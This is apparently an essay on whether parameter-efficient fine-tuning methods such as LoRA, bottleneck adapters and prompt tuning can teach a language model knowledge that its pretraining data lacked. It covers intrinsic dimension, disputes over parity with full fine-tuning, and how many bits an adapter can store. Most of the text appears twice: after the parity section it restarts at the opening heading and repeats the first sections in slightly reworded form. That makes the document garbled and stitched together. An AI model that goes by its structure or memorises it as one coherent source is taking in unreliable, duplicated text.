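# Can parameter-efficient fine-tuning teach a pretrained model what its pretraining data lacked?

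## How small updates work, and what counts as new knowledge

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) adapts a large neural network to new data by training a small set of parameters, usually newly added ones, and leaving the rest unchanged. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what a network computes, and a large language model has billions of them. PEFT is popular because it takes fewer computing resources than training the whole network, and it works well for teaching a model a task or an answer format. Researchers disagree about how well it works when the new data contain something the original training data lacked, such as this month's news or a language that barely appeared in that data.

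A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining. Its developers collect a very large amount of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting each token from the ones before it. Some older models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learned to fill in blanked-out words instead.

Full fine-tuning is further training in which every weight may change. It has two main forms, both of which can also be done with PEFT. Continued pretraining is more next-token prediction, on a large body of plain text from a new domain or period. Instruction tuning trains on pairs of requests and good answers, usually with far less data. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) used up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematics for continued pretraining, and sets of roughly 73 million and 103 million tokens for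 instruction tuning.

Full fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the model for every task. For GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, each copy takes 350 gigabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reduced the task-specific part to 35 megabytes.

### Three families of small update

Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, works on the weight matrices that make up most of a transformer, the standard architecture of language models. It leaves a matrix W as it is and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

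W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. Training changes only A and B. The user picks the rank r, and α is a constant that sets the size of the update. Dividing by r reduces the retuning needed after changing the rank. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so their product is zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. After training, the user can add the update to W permanently, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

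Full fine-tuning of a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a size that occurs in models of about 7 billion weights, trains all 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many, and doubling the rank doubles that count.

The rank limits more than the number of trained parameters. A reduces an input vector of 4096 numbers to 16, and B uses those 16 numbers to form a weighted sum of its 16 columns. What the update adds to the output therefore depends on only 16 directions of the input and always lies in the same 16-dimensional subspace. So LoRA could fall short in two ways. It could have too few parameters to hold the new information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) puts this capacity at 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a small model. LoRA could also have enough parameters but too few independent directions.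 This is a real possibility because Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning makes changes of 10 to 100 times the rank that LoRA users typically choose.

Bottleneck adapters are older than LoRA. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted two small new networks into each layer of a transformer, between its existing parts. Each adapter reduces a vector of d numbers to m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original vector. This takes 2md + d + m parameters, or 132,160 when m = 64 and d = 1,024, the width of the BERT-Large model they used. Because of the nonlinear function, the adapter can't be folded into the original weights, so the tuned model does extra work on every input. Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 30% for this design on GPT-2, an early language model,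 with one short input at a time. The word "adapter" has since taken on a broader meaning. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for these methods, uses it for all small, separable modules on frozen models, including LoRA.

Prompt tuning and prefix tuning leave all of the model's weights unchanged and train extra input instead. A model converts each token of its input to a vector, and in an ordinary prompt those vectors come from a fixed table. Prompt tuning, from *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), puts a few additional vectors before the input and trains them. They can take any values, including values that match no word. Five such vectors for an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, contain 20,480 numbers in total. Prefix tuning, from *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), does the same at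 every layer, supplying trained keys and values to the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer through which each position in the text draws on other positions. Lester and colleagues note that bottleneck adapters change the function the network applies to its input, while a trained prompt changes only the input. A trained prompt can therefore use only computations that the frozen model can already perform.

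### Kinds of novelty

"New knowledge" covers at least three different things, and they make different demands on a small update.

A stranger's phone number is an arbitrary association because nothing the model knows makes one digit more likely than another. A random ten-digit number therefore takes about 33 bits to store, and learning a thousand such numbers doesn't help the model learn the next.

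The name of a city's new mayor is a new fact in a familiar form. The model already represents the city, the role of mayor, and the way newspapers write about elections. It lacks the link between the city and the new mayor. That link is partly arbitrary, because general knowledge narrows the candidates but doesn't determine who won. The model can still easily process the sentence that reports the result.

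When a language hardly occurs in the pretraining data, or a model that has seen only holiday photographs is given an X-ray, the model lacks basic regularities such as word endings, grammar or textures. There may be a great many of these, but they are shared across examples, so a rule of grammar learned once helps with every later sentence. The risk is that the frozen layers discard the very distinctions that the new data depend on, because a small module attached to those layers can use only the information they pass along.

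Real datasets mix these. A year of news is mostly familiar grammar, with many new links and some arbitrary numbers and dates. When prediction error drops, it's often unclear which of these accounts for the drop.

Papers use the phrase "domain shift" for two different gaps. Pretraining shift is the difference between the pretraining data and the data of the task the model is adapted to. Biderman and colleagues mean pretraining shift when they suggest that low ranks do well on English mathematics problems because those problems are closer to the pretraining data than code is. Test shift is the difference between the fine-tuning data and the data the tuned model is later tested on. Lester and colleagues studied test shift by tuning T5 on questions about Wikipedia passages, either with a trained prompt or with full fine-tuning, and testing it on six other question sets. On questions from school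 textbooks, the trained prompt scored 66.8 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, and full fine-tuning scored 54.3. The prompt did slightly better on three of the other sets and slightly worse on two. Li and Liang likewise found that prefix tuning did better than full fine-tuning on topics missing from the fine-tuning data.

Lester and colleagues explain such results by suggesting that a frozen model has less room to overfit the quirks of one dataset. T5 had already seen plenty of English in pretraining, presumably including textbook English, so the results don't show that small updates work well with unfamiliar material. Changing the model very little is an advantage under test shift, but it may become a problem under pretraining shift, where the model has to change.

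### Showing that something was absent from pretraining

Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, so an experimenter who wants to teach a model something new must first establish that the data didn't already contain it. Experimenters usually do this in one of three ways, each of which can fail.

The safest way to ensure that data are new to a model is to invent them. Tan and colleagues draw sequences of 64 tokens at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries exactly 704 bits. If the random number generator is sound, no model can encode such sequences in fewer bits on average unless training has stored something about them. The guarantee is weaker for invented facts, because a model can guess some of them from what it already knows. For example, it can infer from a made-up novelist's Hungarian name that she was probably born in Hungary, without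 training on the new data. Random tokens avoid this problem, but they are unlike anything people want a model to learn. A pretrained model also starts out worse than chance on them, because it assigns higher probability to text that resembles language, and the update has to undo that bias before it can store anything.

Dates are a more natural way to identify new knowledge. If a model's training data end in a certain month, reports of later events should be new to it. But published cutoffs are approximate, and developers may add newer text in later rounds of training. Articles written after the cutoff also repeat many older facts, and some of the events they report were scheduled before it, so a model can earn credit on a test built from them through old knowledge or good guesses. A model may also know very little about the last months before its cutoff, because people keep writing about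 events for years afterward. Facts from those months count as old by date but may be nearly as new to the model as later ones.

The third way is to question the model before any tuning and keep the questions it gets wrong. This selects facts the model fails to produce, which can include facts it already has. A model may fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another, and fine-tuning may then only teach it the wording. Also, if a model's answers vary between attempts, it will get some of the selected questions right on a second try, so its score will improve without any training. Asking each question several times in several wordings reduces the problem. So does comparing the model with a control tuned on unrelated facts in the same format, since any gain in the control can't come from learning the facts being tested.

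### The early parity results and the explanation for them

The papers that introduced these methods between 2019 and 2021 reported that the methods matched full fine-tuning or came very close. Houlsby and colleagues trained parameters equal to 3.6% of the model for each task and averaged 80.0 on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning. Li and Liang trained 0.1% of the parameters and matched full fine-tuning at turning data tables into sentences, but fell a little short at summarizing news. Lester and colleagues reported that trained prompts matched full fine-tuning once the model reached 11 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to train 4.7 million parameters for GPT-3, under 0.003% of the model. LoRA scored 73.4% on translating questions into database queries and full fine-tuning scored 73.8%, a difference within the noise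 of about half a point. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA scored 91.7% and full fine-tuning 89.5%. When they applied LoRA to two of the attention matrices in each layer, rank 1 did as well as rank 64 on both tasks.

How can so few numbers be enough? The answer at the time was the low intrinsic dimension hypothesis: adaptation needs few degrees of freedom because pretraining has already supplied the features. The measurement behind it comes from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. Their illustration is a vector of 1,000 parameters that has to satisfy ten conditions: the first hundred entries must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. There are 1,000 numbers to set and only ten things to get right, so the problem has an intrinsic dimension of 10. For a neural network nobody can count the conditions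 directly. Instead they fix the starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P, and train only a short vector z of d numbers, which sets all the weights at once:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

They then raise d until the network reaches 90% of its normal performance. A network with 199,210 weights that recognizes handwritten digits reached that level at d = 750.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the procedure to pretrained language models. RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, needed only 207 trained numbers to reach 90% of its full fine-tuning score at recognizing paraphrases. They also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and repeated the measurement during pretraining. On all six datasets, the number required fell as pretraining went on, and it stayed higher for harder tasks. They interpret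 pretraining as building a kind of code in which ordinary language tasks have short descriptions.

Hu and colleagues were inspired by this to develop LoRA, and conjectured that the change to each weight matrix also has low rank. The conjecture is an analogy and doesn't follow from the measurements. For example, an update formed by multiplying a fixed random 4096 by 4096 matrix by a single trained number has one degree of freedom but almost certainly has full rank. A task can therefore be simple in Aghajanyan and colleagues' sense and still require a change that no low-rank product can reproduce.

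The measure is also less exact than a single figure suggests. Ninety percent of full performance is a lenient threshold, and when Li and colleagues required full performance, the dimension rose nearly to the total number of weights in some cases. More recently, *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) cautions that such estimates depend on the chosen tolerance and the optimizer.

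The 2018 experiments hint at where the hypothesis should fail. Li and colleagues gave the 50,000 digit images random labels, which the network could only memorize, as with phone numbers. The intrinsic dimension rose from about 750 to 190,000, or 3.8 dimensions per label. They also scrambled the pixels of every image in the same fixed way. A convolutional network, whose design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together, then needed 1,400 dimensions, up from 290. A fully connected network, which makes no such assumption, stayed at 750, so the scrambled images were no harder in themselves. They no longer fit the convolutional network's design, and that looks a lot like unfamiliar structure. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the numbers don't carry over to language models. But if few dimensions are enough because the model already has the features it needs, more should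 be needed when it lacks them.

### How well the parity claims held up

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, found a flaw in how several papers had measured parity with full fine-tuning. The papers used the same examples to decide when to stop training and to report the final score, so a lucky stopping point could inflate the score. When Chen and colleagues split such a set in two, prefix tuning reached 57.8% accuracy with a different half for each purpose and 67.2% with the same half for both. Full fine-tuning rose only from 79.3% to 79.6%. The flaw affects the prompt-tuning result of Lester and colleagues, but not LoRA, which Chen and colleagues expressly exempt, or the GLUE results of Houlsby and colleagues, which the benchmark's own server scored.

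Chen and colleagues kept the sets separate and ran twelve English tasks on RoBERTa, 10 to 20 times each. On tasks with fewer than 1,000 examples, LoRA averaged 70.6 and full fine-tuning 62.7. LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 1.9 points on tasks with 1,000 to 10,000 examples and by 0.7 points on larger ones, and every other PEFT method also trailed. These gaps are modest, and I think they weaken the case for parity slightly rather than refute it.

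## How small updates work, and what counts as new knowledge

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) adapts a large neural network to new data by training a small set of parameters, usually added ones, while the rest of the network stays unchanged. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what a network computes, and a large language model has billions of them. PEFT is popular because it takes less memory and computation than training the whole network, and it works well for teaching a model a task or an answer format. Researchers disagree about how well it works when the new data contain something the original training data lacked, such as this month's news or a language that barely appeared in it.

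A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining. Its developers collect a very large body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. Some older models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learned to fill in blanked-out words instead.

Full fine-tuning is further training in which every weight may change. Like PEFT, it takes two main forms. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token in a large body of plain text from a new domain or period. Instruction tuning uses pairs of requests and good answers, and usually much less text. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) ran continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematics, and instruction tuning on sets of roughly 73 million and 103 million tokens.

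Full fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the model for every task. For GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, each copy takes 350 gigabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) reduced the task-specific part to 35 megabytes in *LoRA*.

### Three families of small update

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, works on the weight matrices that make up most of a transformer, the standard architecture of language models. It leaves a matrix W as it is and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

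W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. Training changes only A and B. The user picks the rank r, and the constant α scales the update. Dividing by r reduces the retuning needed after changing the rank. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so the product BA is zero and training begins from the pretrained model. After training, the user can add the update to W, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

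A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a size that occurs in models of about 7 billion weights, has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning trains all of them. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. Doubling the rank doubles this count.

The rank limits more than the number of trained parameters, though. A reduces an input vector of 4096 numbers to 16, and B uses those 16 as weights in a sum of its 16 columns. The update's contribution to the output therefore depends on only 16 directions of the input and always lies in the same 16-dimensional subspace of the output. So LoRA could have too few parameters to hold the new information, or enough parameters but too few independent directions. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) puts LoRA's capacity at 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a small model. A shortage of directions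 is also plausible, because Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning makes changes whose rank is 10 to 100 times what LoRA users typically choose.

Bottleneck adapters are an older method. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted two small new networks into each layer of a transformer, between its existing parts. Each adapter reduces a vector of d numbers to m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d and adds it to the original vector. This takes 2md + d + m parameters, or 132,160 when m = 64 and d = 1,024, the width of the BERT-Large model they used. Because of the nonlinear step, the adapter can't be merged into the original weights, so the tuned model does extra work on every input. Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 30% for this design on GPT-2, an early language model, with one short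 input at a time. The word "adapter" has since taken on a broader meaning, and *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for these methods, uses it for all small, separable modules on frozen models, including LoRA.

Prompt tuning and prefix tuning keep the model's weights fixed and train extra input. A model first converts each input token to a vector, and in an ordinary prompt those vectors come from a fixed table. Prompt tuning, described in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), puts a few additional vectors before the input and lets training set them to any values, including values that match no word. Five such vectors for an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, come to 20,480 numbers. Prefix tuning, described in *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), does the same at every layer by supplying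 trained keys and values to the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer through which each position in the text draws on other positions. Lester and colleagues point out that bottleneck adapters change the function the network applies to its input, whereas a trained prompt changes only the input. A trained prompt can therefore use only computations that the frozen model can already perform.

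### Kinds of novelty

"New knowledge" covers at least three different things, and they make different demands on a small update.

A stranger's phone number is an arbitrary association. Nothing the model knows makes one digit more likely than another, so a random ten-digit number takes about 33 bits to store, and learning a thousand such numbers doesn't help the model learn the next one.

The name of a city's new mayor is a new fact in a familiar form. The model already represents the city, the role of a mayor, and the way newspapers write about elections. It lacks a link between the city and its new mayor. That link is still partly arbitrary, because general knowledge narrows the candidates but doesn't determine who won. The sentence that reports the result is easy for the model to process.

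A pretrained model lacks the basic regularities of a language that hardly occurs in its pretraining data, such as word endings and grammar. Similarly, a model trained only on holiday photographs lacks the textures found in X-rays. There may be many such regularities, but they are shared across examples, so a grammar rule learned once helps with later sentences. However, the frozen layers may discard the distinctions that the new data depend on, and a small module attached to those layers can use only the information they pass on.

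Real datasets mix these. A year of news is mostly familiar grammar, with many new links and a small share of arbitrary numbers and dates, and it's often unclear which of these a drop in prediction error comes from.

Papers also use "domain shift" for two different gaps. Pretraining shift is the difference between a model's pretraining data and the data for the task it is adapted to. Biderman and colleagues mean this when they suggest that low ranks do well on English mathematics problems because those are closer to the pretraining data than code is. Test shift is the difference between the fine-tuning data and the data used to test the tuned model. Lester and colleagues studied test shift by tuning T5 on questions about Wikipedia passages and testing it on six other question sets. On questions from school textbooks, the trained prompt scored 66.8 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct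 answer, while full fine-tuning scored 54.3. The prompt did slightly better on three of the other sets and slightly worse on two. Li and Liang also found that prefix tuning did better than full fine-tuning on topics missing from the fine-tuning data.

Lester and colleagues attribute such results to a frozen model having less room to overfit the quirks of one dataset. The results don't show that small updates are good with unfamiliar material, because T5 had already seen plenty of English in pretraining, presumably including textbook English. Changing little is an advantage under test shift, but it may become a problem under pretraining shift, where the model has to change.

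### Showing that something was absent from pretraining

Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, so an experimenter who wants to teach a model something new first has to establish that it is new.

The safest way to ensure that data are new to a model is to invent them. Tan and colleagues build sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries exactly 704, and no model can encode such sequences in fewer bits on average unless training has stored something about them. Invented data that resemble facts give a weaker guarantee, because a model can sometimes guess them. A made-up novelist with a Hungarian name was probably born in Hungary, so a model that gets this right may have inferred it from the name rather than learned it from the new training data. Purely random data, however, are unlike anything people want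 a model to learn. A pretrained model also starts out worse than chance on random tokens, because its predictions are fitted to language, and the update has to undo that fit before it can store anything.

Dates are a more natural way to define new knowledge. If a model's training data end in a certain month, reports of later events should be new to it. But published cutoffs are approximate, and developers may add newer text in later rounds of training. Articles written after the cutoff also repeat many older facts, and some later events were scheduled before it. A test built from such articles can therefore mistake old knowledge or good guesses for new learning. Dates can also make new facts look old. People keep writing about an event for years, so the training data may contain very little about the last months before the cutoff, and facts from those months may be nearly as new to the model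 as later ones.

Researchers can also test the model before any tuning and keep the questions it gets wrong. This finds facts the model can't produce, which include some it learned in pretraining. A model may fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another, and fine-tuning may then teach it only the wording. If the model's answers also vary between attempts, a set of questions selected for failure will show improvement on a second try even without training. Asking each question several times in several wordings reduces these problems. A control model tuned on unrelated facts in the same format also helps, because whatever it gains can't be knowledge of the facts in question.

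### The early parity results and the explanation for them

The papers that introduced these methods between 2019 and 2021 reported results equal or very close to those of full fine-tuning. Houlsby and colleagues trained parameters equal to 3.6% of the model for each task and averaged 80.0 on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning. Li and Liang trained 0.1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and matched it at turning data tables into sentences, though they fell a little short at summarizing news. Lester and colleagues reported that trained prompts matched full fine-tuning once the model reached 11 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to train 4.7 million parameters for GPT-3, under 0.003% of the model's size. LoRA scored 73.4% on translating questions into database queries and full fine-tuning scored 73.8%, a difference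 within the noise of about half a point. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA scored higher, 91.7% to 89.5%. When they applied LoRA to two of the attention matrices in each layer, rank 1 did as well as rank 64 on both tasks.

How can so few numbers be enough? The answer at the time was the low intrinsic dimension hypothesis: adaptation needs few degrees of freedom because pretraining has already supplied the features. The measurement behind it comes from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. Their illustration is a vector of 1,000 parameters that has to satisfy ten conditions: the first hundred entries must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. There are 1,000 numbers to set and only ten things to get right, so the problem has an intrinsic dimension of 10. For a neural network nobody can count the conditions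 directly. Instead they fix the starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P, and train only a short vector z of d numbers, which sets all the weights at once:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

They then raise d until the network reaches 90% of its normal performance. A network that recognizes handwritten digits and has 199,210 weights reached that level at d = 750.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the procedure to pretrained language models. RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, needed 207 trained numbers to reach 90% of the score it gets from full fine-tuning at recognizing paraphrases. They also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and repeated the measurement during pretraining. The number required fell over time on the six datasets they tried, and stayed higher for harder tasks. They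 interpret this to mean that pretraining builds a kind of code in which ordinary language tasks have short descriptions.

Inspired by this, Hu and colleagues based LoRA on the conjecture that the change to each weight matrix also has low rank. The conjecture is an analogy and doesn't follow from the measurements. For example, an update made by multiplying a fixed random 4096 by 4096 matrix by a single trained number has one degree of freedom but almost certainly has full rank. A task can therefore be simple in Aghajanyan and colleagues' sense, needing few trained parameters, and still need a weight change that no low-rank product can reproduce.

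A single figure for intrinsic dimension is also less definite than it looks. The threshold of 90 percent of full performance is lenient, and when Li and colleagues required full performance, the dimension in some cases rose nearly to the total number of weights. More recently, *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) cautions that such estimates depend on the chosen tolerance and the optimizer.

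The 2018 experiments hint at where the hypothesis should stop working. Li and colleagues gave 50,000 digit images random labels, which a network can only memorize, as in the phone-number case. The intrinsic dimension rose from about 750 to 190,000, or 3.8 numbers per label. They also scrambled the pixels of every image in the same fixed way. The intrinsic dimension then rose from 290 to 1,400 for a convolutional network, whose design relies on neighboring pixels being related, but stayed at 750 for a fully connected network, whose design does not. For the convolutional network, the scrambled images look a lot like unfamiliar structure, because they no longer fit the assumption built into its design. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the numbers don't carry over to language models. But if few degrees of freedom suffice because the features are already there, we would expect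 more to be needed when they aren't.

### How well the parity claims held up

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, found a flaw in how several papers had measured parity with full fine-tuning. They used the same examples to decide when to stop training and to report the final score, so a lucky stopping point could inflate the score. Chen and colleagues tested the effect by splitting such a set in two. Using the same half for both purposes, instead of separate halves, raised the accuracy of prefix tuning from 57.8% to 67.2%, but that of full fine-tuning only from 79.3% to 79.6%. The flaw affects the prompt-tuning result of Lester and colleagues. It doesn't affect LoRA, which Chen and colleagues explicitly exempt, or the GLUE scores of Houlsby and colleagues, which came from the benchmark's own server.

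Chen and colleagues kept the validation and test sets separate and ran twelve English tasks on RoBERTa, 10 to 20 times each. On tasks with fewer than 1,000 examples, LoRA averaged 70.6 and full fine-tuning 62.7. LoRA trailed by 1.9 points on tasks with 1,000 to 10,000 examples and by 0.7 on larger ones, where every PEFT method scored below full fine-tuning. Gaps of this size qualify the claim that PEFT matches full fine-tuning more than they refute it.

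Careless measurement can also favor full fine-tuning, mostly through the choice of learning rate, which sets the size of the steps that training takes. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of 400 million parameters to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.1 points at the usual learning rates, but LoRA was ahead by 0.4 when both rates were chosen by the same search. That is one task and one small model, but *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found in over 3,000 experiments that LoRA and its variants depend on the learning rate more than on any other setting. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. A gap of a point or two between LoRA and full fine-tuning,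 in either direction, may therefore come from the settings alone.

The choice of tasks is a larger limitation, and better tuning doesn't remove it. Both proponents and critics worked mostly with English material of a kind that pretraining had covered well, and Biderman and colleagues call the tasks behind the low-rank hypothesis relatively easy for modern models. Hu and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they did not expect a small rank to work for every task. For example, they thought retraining the entire model could certainly beat LoRA at a small rank on a task in a different language from the pretraining data.

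## Random strings and invented phone numbers: how much an adapter can store

Tan and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on their random sequences, which a model can only memorize, and measured how many bits of new information the adapters could hold. Their method comes from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to whole models.

### Measuring storage in bits

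A language model's predictions can serve to compress text. If the model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), a standard coding method can write x in −log₂ p(x) bits, so better predictions give shorter codes. Tan and colleagues' sequences carry 704 bits each, so they count the bits that an adapter has memorized about a sequence as

m(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x))

If the tuned model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, the adapter has stored 604 bits about it. Tan and colleagues add up the stored bits over the training sequences and repeat the experiment with more sequences until the total stops growing. They take the largest total as the adapter's capacity and divide it by the number of trained parameters. On 1,024 random sequences that the model had never seen, the average stayed below 0.25 bits, so the stored bits were about the training sequences.

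The main experiments used a model of 2.2 million parameters, pretrained on Wikipedia text and small enough to train for 256,000 steps. The total number of bits stored leveled off as the training set grew. One adapter stored 109,000 bits when trained on 436 sequences and 121,000 bits when trained on four times as many. The table gives the stored bits per trained parameter after a short and a long run. The feed-forward layers listed there are the parts of a transformer that process each position in the text separately.

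| Method | Trained parameters | 16,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, feed-forward layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 3, all layers | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all layers | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
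| Prompt tuning, 190 vectors | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

At rank 16, LoRA stored 86% as much per parameter as full fine-tuning. It stored less per parameter at rank 1, so total storage grew slightly faster than the parameter count, roughly as r^1.13 for rank r. An adapter on the feed-forward layers stored about 1.5 times as much as one of nearly the same size on the attention layers.

These figures are lower bounds because they were all still rising when training stopped. The last doubling of the steps raised them by 2 to 7%. The figures for rank-1 adapters on two larger models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family were also still rising. After 16,000 steps, these adapters stored 2.22 bits per parameter on the model with 0.5 billion weights and 2.00 on the one with 1.5 billion. Longer training raised the figure for the smaller model to 2.53.

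Progress that leaves a sequence above 704 bits also doesn't count in the formula. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5 model needs 1,068 bits for a random sequence. When Tan and colleagues trained its adapter on 6,400 sequences, twice as many as in the run that yielded 2.22 bits, the formula gave zero. Training had adapted the model to random tokens in general, which brought even unseen sequences down to about 840 bits, but no training sequence fell below 704.

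A rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million trained parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it would hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model measured has 1.5 billion weights.

### Estimates for whole models

Adapters have a capacity per parameter in the same range as complete models. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models trained from scratch can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits as the range of published estimates.

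The low end of that range comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which used invented biographies instead of random tokens. Each person had a randomly drawn birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender, for a total of 47.6 bits per person. The training text stated these facts in many wordings, and the trained models could answer questions about them. Models of very different sizes and shapes all stored about 2 bits per parameter.

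Reaching that figure required showing the models each fact 1,000 times. With 100 showings, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the models stored only a twentieth as much about the facts they saw 100 times as they had without the junk. How much a model stores therefore depends on its training as well as its number of parameters, which matters for nearly every experiment below.

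### Does an adapter need a pretrained model to store things?

The low intrinsic dimension hypothesis might suggest that an adapter's storage depends on features from pretraining, in which case an adapter should store little on a model without them. Tan and colleagues tested this by attaching the same rank-16 adapter to a pretrained model and to one with random weights. After 64,000 steps, the adapter had stored 2.80 bits per parameter on the pretrained model and only 0.71 on the random one.

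This happened because the random model's final scores, which the model converts into probabilities, were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added a single trained number that multiplied all the scores, storage on the random model rose to 3.23 bits per parameter. The pretrained model reached 2.96 with the same addition.

An earlier study, *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), found that models with random frozen layers stored only 0.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 2.9 for fully trained models. But it trained only the embeddings, the tables that link tokens to vectors, whereas LoRA changes the layers between them.

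Pretraining therefore seems to add no capacity to store arbitrary data, but it does help a model memorize data that resemble what it learned in pretraining. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), GPT-2 memorized news text more easily than medical abstracts, and medical abstracts more easily than random words.

### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Ordinary fine-tuning may use very little of an adapter's capacity. Tan and colleagues compared two ways of training the same rank-4 adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, on a small Qwen2.5 model. In supervised training, the model learns to predict a given correct answer. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

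Supervised training and GRPO both reached about 94% accuracy on three-digit addition. To separate memorized examples from better arithmetic, Tan and colleagues measured how much better each adapter compressed its training answers than similar unseen answers, then subtracted the same difference for control adapters trained on other sums. By this measure, supervised training had stored roughly 193 bits about its 2,000 examples and GRPO roughly 57. Both amounts are tiny for an adapter that could probably hold millions of bits.

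They also planted secrets in the training data, such as a random code belonging to one invented user. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit codes. GRPO stored none of either, because the model has to guess a secret before it can be rewarded for it. The model never guessed an eight-digit code, and for a two-digit code planted 64 times, at most 10 of its 1,536 attempts were right. This kind of reinforcement learning is close to useless for teaching a model facts it doesn't have and can't guess, whatever the size of the adapter.

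### Random identifiers and the case against low rank

Two years earlier, a memorization test had seemed to show that low rank itself prevents LoRA from storing new knowledge. In *MoRA*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2 7B on 10,000 pairs of random identifiers, each with 32 hexadecimal digits, to produce the second of each pair when given the first. Full fine-tuning got every character right within 500 steps, and LoRA at rank 256 took 700 steps. At rank 8, LoRA had 10.7% of characters right after 700 steps, which is about what guessing achieves.

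Storage capacity can't have been the problem. A standard random identifier contains 122 random bits, so the whole set comes to about 1.2 million bits. A rank-8 adapter on this model has about 20 million parameters and should hold around 40 million bits. The rank-8 adapter was also learning, but late, and its accuracy jumped to 54.2% by step 900 of the 1,000-step run.

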